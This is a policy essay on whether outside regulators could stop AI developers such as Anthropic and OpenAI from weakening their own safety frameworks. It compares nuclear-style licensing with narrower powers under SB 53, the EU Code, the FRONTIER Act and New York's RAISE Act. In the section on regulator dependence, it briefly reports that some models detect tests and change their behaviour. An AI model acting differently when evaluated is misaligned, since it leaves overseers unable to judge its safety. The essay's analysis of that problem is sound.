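According to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some conclude that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything, and ask why other companies should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't keep.

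Anthropic revised the policy through its own procedure and says it did so before reaching the higher capability levels that worried it, so the change itself didn't break a rule that was in force. But people who trusted the original promise expected it to hold even when pausing would hurt the company, and it was already obvious in 2023 that a competitor might not pause. Anthropic's best answer is that it expected governments to be ready to coordinate by the time its models became this capable. If so, the promise always depended on what others did, and it would have been better for Anthropic to say so in 2023.

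### Would anyone have been able to stop the change?

No nuclear-style rule applied to Anthropic, so what follows is inference. Suppose a regulator had accepted version 2.2 as the baseline and used the NRC's test for quality assurance programs, which is whether a revision reduces a commitment. This revision clearly would have, because a promise that applied regardless of competitors would now depend on them. Anthropic would have had to submit the change and keep following version 2.2 while it waited for a decision.

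If Anthropic had submitted the change on February 24 and the regulator had done nothing, the NRC's 60-day rule would have let the change take effect on April 25. Under the stricter rule for emergency plans, silence would not have counted as approval. If the regulator had followed the NRC in refusing to offset one change against another, Anthropic couldn't have argued that its new risk reports made up for the weaker promise.

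The regulator would have needed to review only 56 of the rewrite's 86 material changes, because the other 30 added or strengthened commitments.

The regulator might still have approved the change to the pause, but Anthropic's main reason for it would have been much weaker. A nuclear operator can't justify relaxing its safety program by saying that a rival might run a reactor without one, because the rival needs a license too. If every leading AI developer had to meet the same standard, a pause by Anthropic wouldn't have let a company with weaker safeguards take the lead. But a regulator that only enforced companies' voluntary promises would have penalized Anthropic for promising more than its competitors.

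SB 53 was in force but apparently didn't cover the change, because Anthropic had designated the other document as its framework. Anthropic still published the new policy and its reasons on the day the policy took effect. If the promise had been in the compliance framework, the company would have had until March 26 to publish the change and a justification. The blog post would almost certainly have met that requirement, so the result would have been the same.

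**The EU Code.** Anthropic had signed the Code, but the Commission couldn't enforce the relevant parts of the AI Act until August. Anthropic lists its compliance framework among the documents it uses to meet such requirements, so it may not have had to send the new policy to the AI Office. If the policy had counted as its framework under the Code, the office would have received it within five business days of final approval. The office could have asked questions in February, but Anthropic could have gone ahead without answering them.

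Companies that sign the Code promise to develop or use a model only if the risks are acceptable. This promise is much like the one Anthropic removed, and it applies whether or not a company has a clear lead. Anthropic still decides for itself which risks are acceptable, but it would have to leave the Code to drop this promise, because revising its own policy wouldn't be enough.

Nobody outside Anthropic had to approve the rewrite of its framework, and METR's review that spring didn't cover it. GovAI and others commented after Anthropic had published it.

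METR could perhaps have published a list of the weakened commitments on the first day if it had already had the access it gained in October. The list would have told the public little about the pause that Anthropic hadn't already announced, but it would have been more useful for the rest of the rewrite. For example, Anthropic had also dropped a commitment to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and its announcement didn't mention this. On the strict reading, 58 of the 86 changes were silent.

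Anthropic was about as open about changing its pause commitment as any disclosure rule could require, and the change still took effect. Only a right to refuse the change could have prevented it. A duty to list every change would have helped with less publicized ones, since outsiders can't object to a change they haven't noticed.

### OpenAI's revision after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI changed its practices before it changed its framework. On August 18, 2026, it announced that it was strengthening its safeguards. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the attack and the possibility that Astra was approaching the Critical threshold.

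Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks and was still holding off on its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Much of its research on Astra and cybersecurity also remained paused until it could meet a tougher security standard.

OpenAI's pause is some evidence against the collapse claim. The company stopped valuable work when Astra seemed to be approaching a threshold in its own framework, although no regulator could take away a license. It could have raised the threshold first, but when it announced that Astra had reached it, it was still linking to its 2025 update of the framework. However, the pause came just after an embarrassing attack, when OpenAI was under unusual public pressure, so it doesn't show how the company would apply its framework under less pressure.

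It is also unclear who was in charge of the revision. Constantin notes that in July OpenAI dissolved the preparedness team that had been responsible for the framework. The company described this as streamlining before a possible stock market listing.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a new Preparedness Framework by mid-November, but it described many of its new rules in a blog post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company now uses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release. It also believes it should train its most advanced models without live internet access.

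Most of these changes seem to make OpenAI's rules stricter, so even a nuclear-style regulator would have little reason to delay them. But until OpenAI puts them in its framework, it can relax them without revising the framework. If it reconnected its training systems to the internet next year, SB 53's duty to justify a material modification would probably not apply, because the framework would not have changed. OpenAI could still get into trouble if it kept telling the public that the systems were offline.

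The blog post also says that OpenAI's judgments about whether its protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with the internal Safety Advisory Group. If the new framework uses the same words, OpenAI could skip the review without breaking its rules.

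## Would filling the gaps take a license, or would narrower powers do?

Neither SB 53 nor the EU Code lets an outsider block a change that weakens an AI developer's safety framework. A licensing regulator could have this power, but a legislature could also give it to an agency without requiring licenses, and make developers follow their existing framework while the agency decides. Licensing has a clearer advantage at the start, when a regulator needs leverage to get developers to adopt a good framework as the baseline for judging later changes.

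### What advocates would license

Licensing AI had prominent supporters in 2023. In May, Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to take the license away. In July, Markus Anderljung and more than 20 co-authors, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting to the government. Because penalties come only after a violation, they also suggested requiring a license to deploy the most capable models widely, and potentially to develop them.

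More recent proposals would license different things, which affects how a regulator would handle a change to a framework.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) comes closest to proposing licenses for companies. Only developers that submitted to government oversight could train potentially risky models, and access to the newest chips could depend on taking part. The government could then make a company's safety framework a condition of its authorization. A company that wanted to drop a promise to pause would have to apply for an amendment, as a nuclear operator does.

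A license could instead cover a single training run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes secure hardware that could block a very large run unless the developer had a digital license, which an authority would grant after an audit. The license could expire after a set time, so the authority could revoke it by declining to renew. If licenses lasted six months, an auditor could compare the developer's framework with the previous version twice a year. But the developer could weaken the framework the day after an audit and keep training until the next one.

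*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues for licensing AI models, much as the US government licenses or certifies aircraft, drugs and reactors. A developer would have to argue that a model was safe before starting to develop it, and would deal with the regulator again at later stages. According to the paper, such licensing would probably survive a constitutional challenge even if the First Amendment protects language models, because the procedure would give developers enough legal safeguards.

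A model license would work well for stopping dangerous models but not for protecting safety frameworks. The regulator would judge each model on its own safety argument, so a company could weaken its general framework between models without the regulator's approval. It would also be hard to say when a model had changed enough to need a new license. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that developers update their models' weights almost weekly, and considers regulating companies instead. A rule for companies could cover their research practices and the models they use only internally.

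Some members of Congress want to go further. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had safety rules and a process for reviewing models, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office.

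The pause would give the agency the leverage that the NRC has before a reactor opens. Every month of delay would cost the companies money, so they would have a strong reason to submit thorough safety documents. But the pause would stop careful developers as well as careless ones until the agency was set up.

A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have approached licensing more gradually. The Energy Department would have tested advanced models and used the results to help develop standards and licensing procedures, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

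### What OpenAI wants now

OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (June 2026) proposed a national framework that would build on state laws and strengthen CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for testing AI.

OpenAI went further in September. Chris Lehane, who runs its global affairs, called for mandatory national rules based on what models can do and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). He had already said in August that a national law should include a pause mechanism, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

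A pause mechanism could provide the power to stop a developer. If the law also specified what triggers a pause, a developer couldn't avoid one by editing its own framework.

But Lehane doesn't say who would order a pause or whether anyone would have to approve changes to a company's framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that OpenAI's June blueprint describes the preemption of state laws in far more detail than the thresholds, measurement methods and assessors that the system would depend on.

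Some people who support government testing don't want it to turn into licensing. A comment quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* praises the idea of a civilian agency running mostly unclassified tests, because secret testing could become a permit requirement in practice.

### Can a regulator approve a baseline without a measure of acceptable risk?

A licensing regulator has to decide whether a company's framework is good enough, but there is no agreement on how much risk from AI is acceptable. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July, proposes a definition. Under the bill, a developer has reduced the risk enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is.

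Suppose a model would bring $200 billion in benefits but might cause a catastrophe costing $50 trillion. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $50 billion and the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $500 billion and the model fails. Experts could easily disagree about the chance by more than a factor of ten, and no existing test would show who was right. A nuclear regulator can at least compare a calculated dose with a legal limit.

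This is a serious problem for approving a first baseline, but a smaller one for controlling changes. An agency can tell that testing every six months is a weaker commitment than testing every three, even if it doesn't know how dangerous either schedule is. Nuclear regulators also started without a full answer. The NRC adopted numerical goals for reactor risk only in 1986, 24 years after the first version of 50.59. Still, if the agency accepted a poor framework, change control would only stop that framework from getting worse.

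### Would a regulator be too slow?

AI developers revise their frameworks so often that a regulator required to approve every edit would either delay useful corrections or approve changes without reading them properly.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a partial solution for medical devices that use AI. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, describes the agency's "predetermined change control plans" for devices that change after they go on sale. The manufacturer tells the FDA in advance which changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. An AI developer could likewise get approval in advance to replace its tests with newer ones, as long as the new tests passed certain checks.

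However, by early 2025 the FDA had authorized more than 1,250 AI devices but none that used generative AI. Most did narrow jobs such as reading medical scans, so their makers could predict future changes fairly well. An AI developer would find it harder to describe next year's safeguards for abilities that no model has yet. A change control plan would have to cover routine changes and leave the surprising ones for individual review.

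### Would the regulator depend on the companies?

Regulators may also know much less than the companies they supervise. Rost argues that oversight depends on the overseer being able to evaluate what it oversees, and that this is becoming harder with advanced AI. Some models can detect tests and change their behavior, so a regulator with full access to a model may still be unable to determine whether it is safe. Rost compared six ways of governing AI and found more strain where the gap in ability was wider, but acknowledges that weaker institutions may explain the difference.

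The Boeing 737 MAX shows that a licensing authority can end up delegating its judgment to the company it regulates. Airlines couldn't fly the plane until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified it, but the FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work. Boeing had added software that could push the plane's nose down automatically. During development, it increased how far the software could move part of the tail at one time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Some FAA engineers learned of this increase only after the first of the two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had the legal power to reject the change, but this was little use when the people who needed to judge it didn't know about it.

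An agency could spot most weakenings of a framework without much expertise. But if a company said an old safeguard no longer worked or a test was a waste of time, the agency would need its own experts to check this, or money to hire outside ones. If it simply accepted the company's explanation, it would be in much the same position as the FAA.

### Would a license protect the biggest companies?

Established companies can afford safety staff and long applications more easily than new ones. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI company AI Squared, says stricter rules could create a "moat" around companies like OpenAI, though he also thinks the protections may be necessary (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

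High thresholds can reduce this problem by exempting start-ups from the strictest duties. In the FRONTIER Act, those duties would apply only to developers that had revenue of more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years.

A license could still keep a large newcomer out while it waited for approval, but a rule against weakening a framework wouldn't, because the newcomer has no earlier framework to weaken. The rule might favor newcomers too much, since they could begin with vague promises while an established company had to keep its strict ones. To be fair to both, the law would also need minimum standards for everyone.

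Developers that want to be careful may also gain from rules that bind their competitors. The Next Web reports that a Google DeepMind employee still wanted government intervention after OpenAI paused some training, because only the leading companies were in a position to slow down. The employee doubted that xAI would ever slow down voluntarily.

### What narrower powers would change

A legislature could give an agency several of a licensing regulator's powers without making developers apply for a license. In the earlier example, a company deleted a safety test on March 1 and released a model the next day without running that test. The table adds these powers to the example one at a time.

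| Power | Effect on the company |
|---|---|
| Publication within 30 days, as in SB 53 | It releases the model on March 2 and explains the deletion by March 31 |
| 30 days' advance notice, with the old text in force | It must still run the test before any release until March 31 |
| Power to object | The agency can keep the test in force after March 31 |
| Minimum content that includes the test | It can't delete the test at all |
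| Inspection | The agency can check whether it really ran the test |

### Defining a weakening

A legislature would need to define which changes count as weakenings, because a company shouldn't have to wait before improving its framework. The FRONTIER Act defines a "material modification" as a significant change to the framework, including to how the company assesses, reduces or manages catastrophic risk. A Commerce Department official would have to write more detailed criteria. This would be better than SB 53, which leaves developers to define the term, but the Act's definition doesn't distinguish weakenings from improvements.

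A simpler test would be whether the new version lets the company do anything that the old version forbade. Anthropic's longer interval between assessments would have counted as a weakening, and so would Google DeepMind's removal of a fixed baseline from a threshold. If the law applied the test to interpretations and one-off exceptions as well as edits, the test would also have covered the clarification OpenAI made before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex.

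Some improvements would fail this test. For example, a company that replaced an outdated evaluation with a better one could then skip the old one, which its framework had previously forbidden it to do. That is tolerable if failing the test only leads to a review. Nuclear operators also need approval for some changes that turn out to be safe.

A definition provides a test for sorting changes, but it doesn't give anyone authority to act on the result. It also does little about vague frameworks, which have few firm commitments to weaken. Combined with a duty to list every change, it would at least help an agency identify which changes to examine.

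### Advance notice

Advance notice gives people time to react before a change takes effect. California's attorney general already gets 21 days' notice of certain changes to OpenAI's structure. A law could require similar notice before a developer weakens its safety policy, and keep the existing policy in force during the notice period. Changes that strengthen the policy could take effect immediately.

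If Anthropic had given 30 days' notice on February 24, 2026, that it would drop its promise to pause regardless of what competitors did, the promise would have remained in force until March 26. During that time, employees, customers and outside evaluators could have argued against the change, and lawmakers could have asked Anthropic to explain it, but Anthropic could still have dropped the promise when the notice period ended.

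A notice requirement therefore makes a developer wait, as prior approval would, but the developer doesn't need anyone's consent. The delay could occasionally be harmful. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, a developer might have wanted to stop certain hacking tests immediately, even if its framework required them. The law could let developers suspend a dangerous test at once, as long as they also held back any release that depended on the result.

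The FRONTIER Act doesn't require advance notice. A developer would have up to 30 days after a material modification to publish its justification, as under SB 53.

### A power to object

An agency with the power to object could use the notice period to block a change that weakens a safety policy. If it did nothing, the change would take effect. This is a limited form of prior approval, much like the NRC's 60-day rule for quality assurance programs. It would suit an industry that revises its documents often, because the agency could let most changes through and concentrate on a few.

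An understaffed agency might let important changes through too, so a legislature could list a few commitments that developers can't change without the agency's written consent, as the NRC requires for emergency plans. The list might include the conditions for pausing development and the security of model weights.

The grounds for objecting matter at least as much as the deadline. If the agency had to prove that a model was dangerous, it would be as poorly placed as the European Commission to stop a company from gradually weakening its framework. A better rule would make the company show that the new text protects the public as well as the old one, or that the old commitment served no purpose. The company could challenge the agency's decision in court, but the old text would stay in force in the meantime.

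The FRONTIER Act includes no such power, and it might prevent states from creating one. It would bar them from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in several areas. For example, states could not require approval as a condition of developing or releasing a model if the requirement related to reducing catastrophic risks. The bill might not cover a state rule that applied only to framework changes, but developers would probably argue that it did.

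### Minimum content

Minimum requirements would stop a company from revising some of its commitments, just as a nuclear plant cannot revise its legal dose limit. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department issue these requirements for all large developers' frameworks and review them at least once a year.

A minimum written by the government would supply part of an approved baseline without requiring the government to accept the rest of a company's framework. If the minimum required a test every 12 months, a company that had promised one every three months could still relax its schedule to every 12. A power to object to such changes could protect the stricter promise.

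The bill also doesn't specify how demanding the minimum has to be. The regulations must address the subjects a framework has to cover, including risk thresholds and cybersecurity, but an unambitious official could require little more than a description of each. Setting a specific danger threshold would bring back the problem of deciding how much risk is acceptable.

A modest set of minimum rules could avoid most of that problem. The rules could require a fixed point of comparison for every threshold, a named person in charge of every major decision, and a completed risk assessment before every release. They would make it harder to weaken a framework without anyone noticing, though they wouldn't make the framework safe.

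### Licensing the inspectors

The FRONTIER Act would license inspectors instead of developers. The largest developers would have to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department. The organization would have a right to see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems, subject to reasonable security rules.

These organizations would assess whether a developer's framework is adequate as well as whether the developer follows it. They would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the developer at the same time. If an organization decided, based on new information, that its earlier favorable finding was no longer valid, it would have seven days to say so. The Commerce Department could also order an extra assessment at any time.

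This would provide most of what inspection power offers. A developer can currently ask METR to leave, but under the bill it would always need a licensed verifier. The verifier could publicly call a rewritten framework inadequate, and the government could demand the full report and the supporting material.

The developer would still choose and hire the verifier, which would create some of the problems that the Gujarat experiment found with pollution auditors. The bill requires rules on conflicts of interest, and a verifier could lose its license for bad work. But the verifier would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless it committed willful misconduct, which would remove one reason to be careful.

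A verifier couldn't make the developer restore a deleted commitment. It could recommend corrections, and the developer would have to describe its response within 14 days. Under the bill, later regulations would determine when a correction is mandatory.

### Registration under New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act makes registration a condition of operating from January 1, 2027. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the costs of administering the law (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*).

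The statement mostly identifies the company, so this is less like a license than it sounds. It must give the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts. The company has to renew it every two years, or sooner if the model's ownership or the information in the statement changes. Section 1428 doesn't let the state refuse a complete statement because the company's safety framework is poor, or suspend it because the company has weakened the framework.

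The penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day, on top of any unpaid costs and other penalties under the law. OpenAI earns that much in less than a second at the revenue rate reported in August. The FRONTIER Act has a nearly identical registration rule with annual renewal and a penalty of $10,000 a day, which OpenAI earns in about eight seconds.

The rest of the RAISE Act is close to SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two laws' framework requirements as identical. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the original bill would also have required developers to hire outside auditors. Legislators removed that requirement before the law was final.

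New York goes beyond California by creating an office to supervise developers. It will be part of the Department of Financial Services, which already regulates banks and insurers. The law firm Davis Polk says the office will enforce some provisions and the state's attorney general will enforce others. Developers must send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026). IRMI, a publisher of risk and insurance information, says that from 2028 the office will publish an annual report that can recommend changes to the law.

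The office's power to make rules may matter more than registration. Under New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026), the office can consider further reporting and publication requirements, including requiring companies to send it their frameworks. It could probably ask for a list of weakened commitments with each new version of a framework. It might even be able to require the list before a change took effect, since that is still a reporting duty. A rule that kept the old text in force, or let the office reject the new one, would go well beyond reporting and would probably need a new law.

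Registration by itself therefore supplies none of the five functions. The state uses it to identify which companies to supervise and to charge them part of the cost. Legislators could later turn New York's registration into a licensing system for AI developers by letting the office refuse or suspend a registration because of an inadequate framework, but the state would need much larger penalties to enforce it.

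### When do these powers become a license?

A law could combine all these powers with a power to stop dangerous activity. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The first order could last up to 45 days, and later ones up to 90 days each. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes another bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm.

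Even then, the company wouldn't necessarily need a license. The clearest difference is what happens if the agency does nothing. A company that needs a license can't start business until the agency agrees. Under the narrower powers, it could start business, release models and improve its framework without permission, unless the agency acted to stop it.

The difference gets smaller if some changes always need written consent. A company would then need consent to drop a promise to pause, just as a nuclear operator needs it to weaken its emergency plan. But if the agency refused, the company would only have to keep its old promise. It wouldn't lose its permission to operate, because it never needed any. Calling this a license would stretch the word to cover almost any rule that requires official consent.

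Defenders of the collapse claim could accept that wider meaning and say that change control needs a license because it needs somebody outside the company who can refuse a change. The claim would then be much easier to defend, but it would no longer be an argument for licensing developers. A legislature could satisfy it by creating a power to object to changes that weaken a safety policy, backed by inspection and serious penalties.

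The narrower powers still wouldn't give a regulator the leverage that a license provides at the start. An agency could treat developers' published frameworks as the first baselines, but companies might weaken them before the law took effect. Congress could prevent this by using the versions in force on the day a bill was introduced, or it could copy the Seveso Directive's deadline for existing sites. Neither approach would make a vague framework precise, so the minimum requirements would have to provide much of the precision that a first license application provides at a nuclear plant.

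The FRONTIER Act is the most developed of the narrower proposals, and it was still waiting for a committee hearing in September. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could reach a House vote in December. The bill would supply much of the structure, including registration, minimum requirements, inspectors and emergency orders. But a developer could weaken its framework first and justify the change up to 30 days later, as long as the framework still met the minimum requirements.
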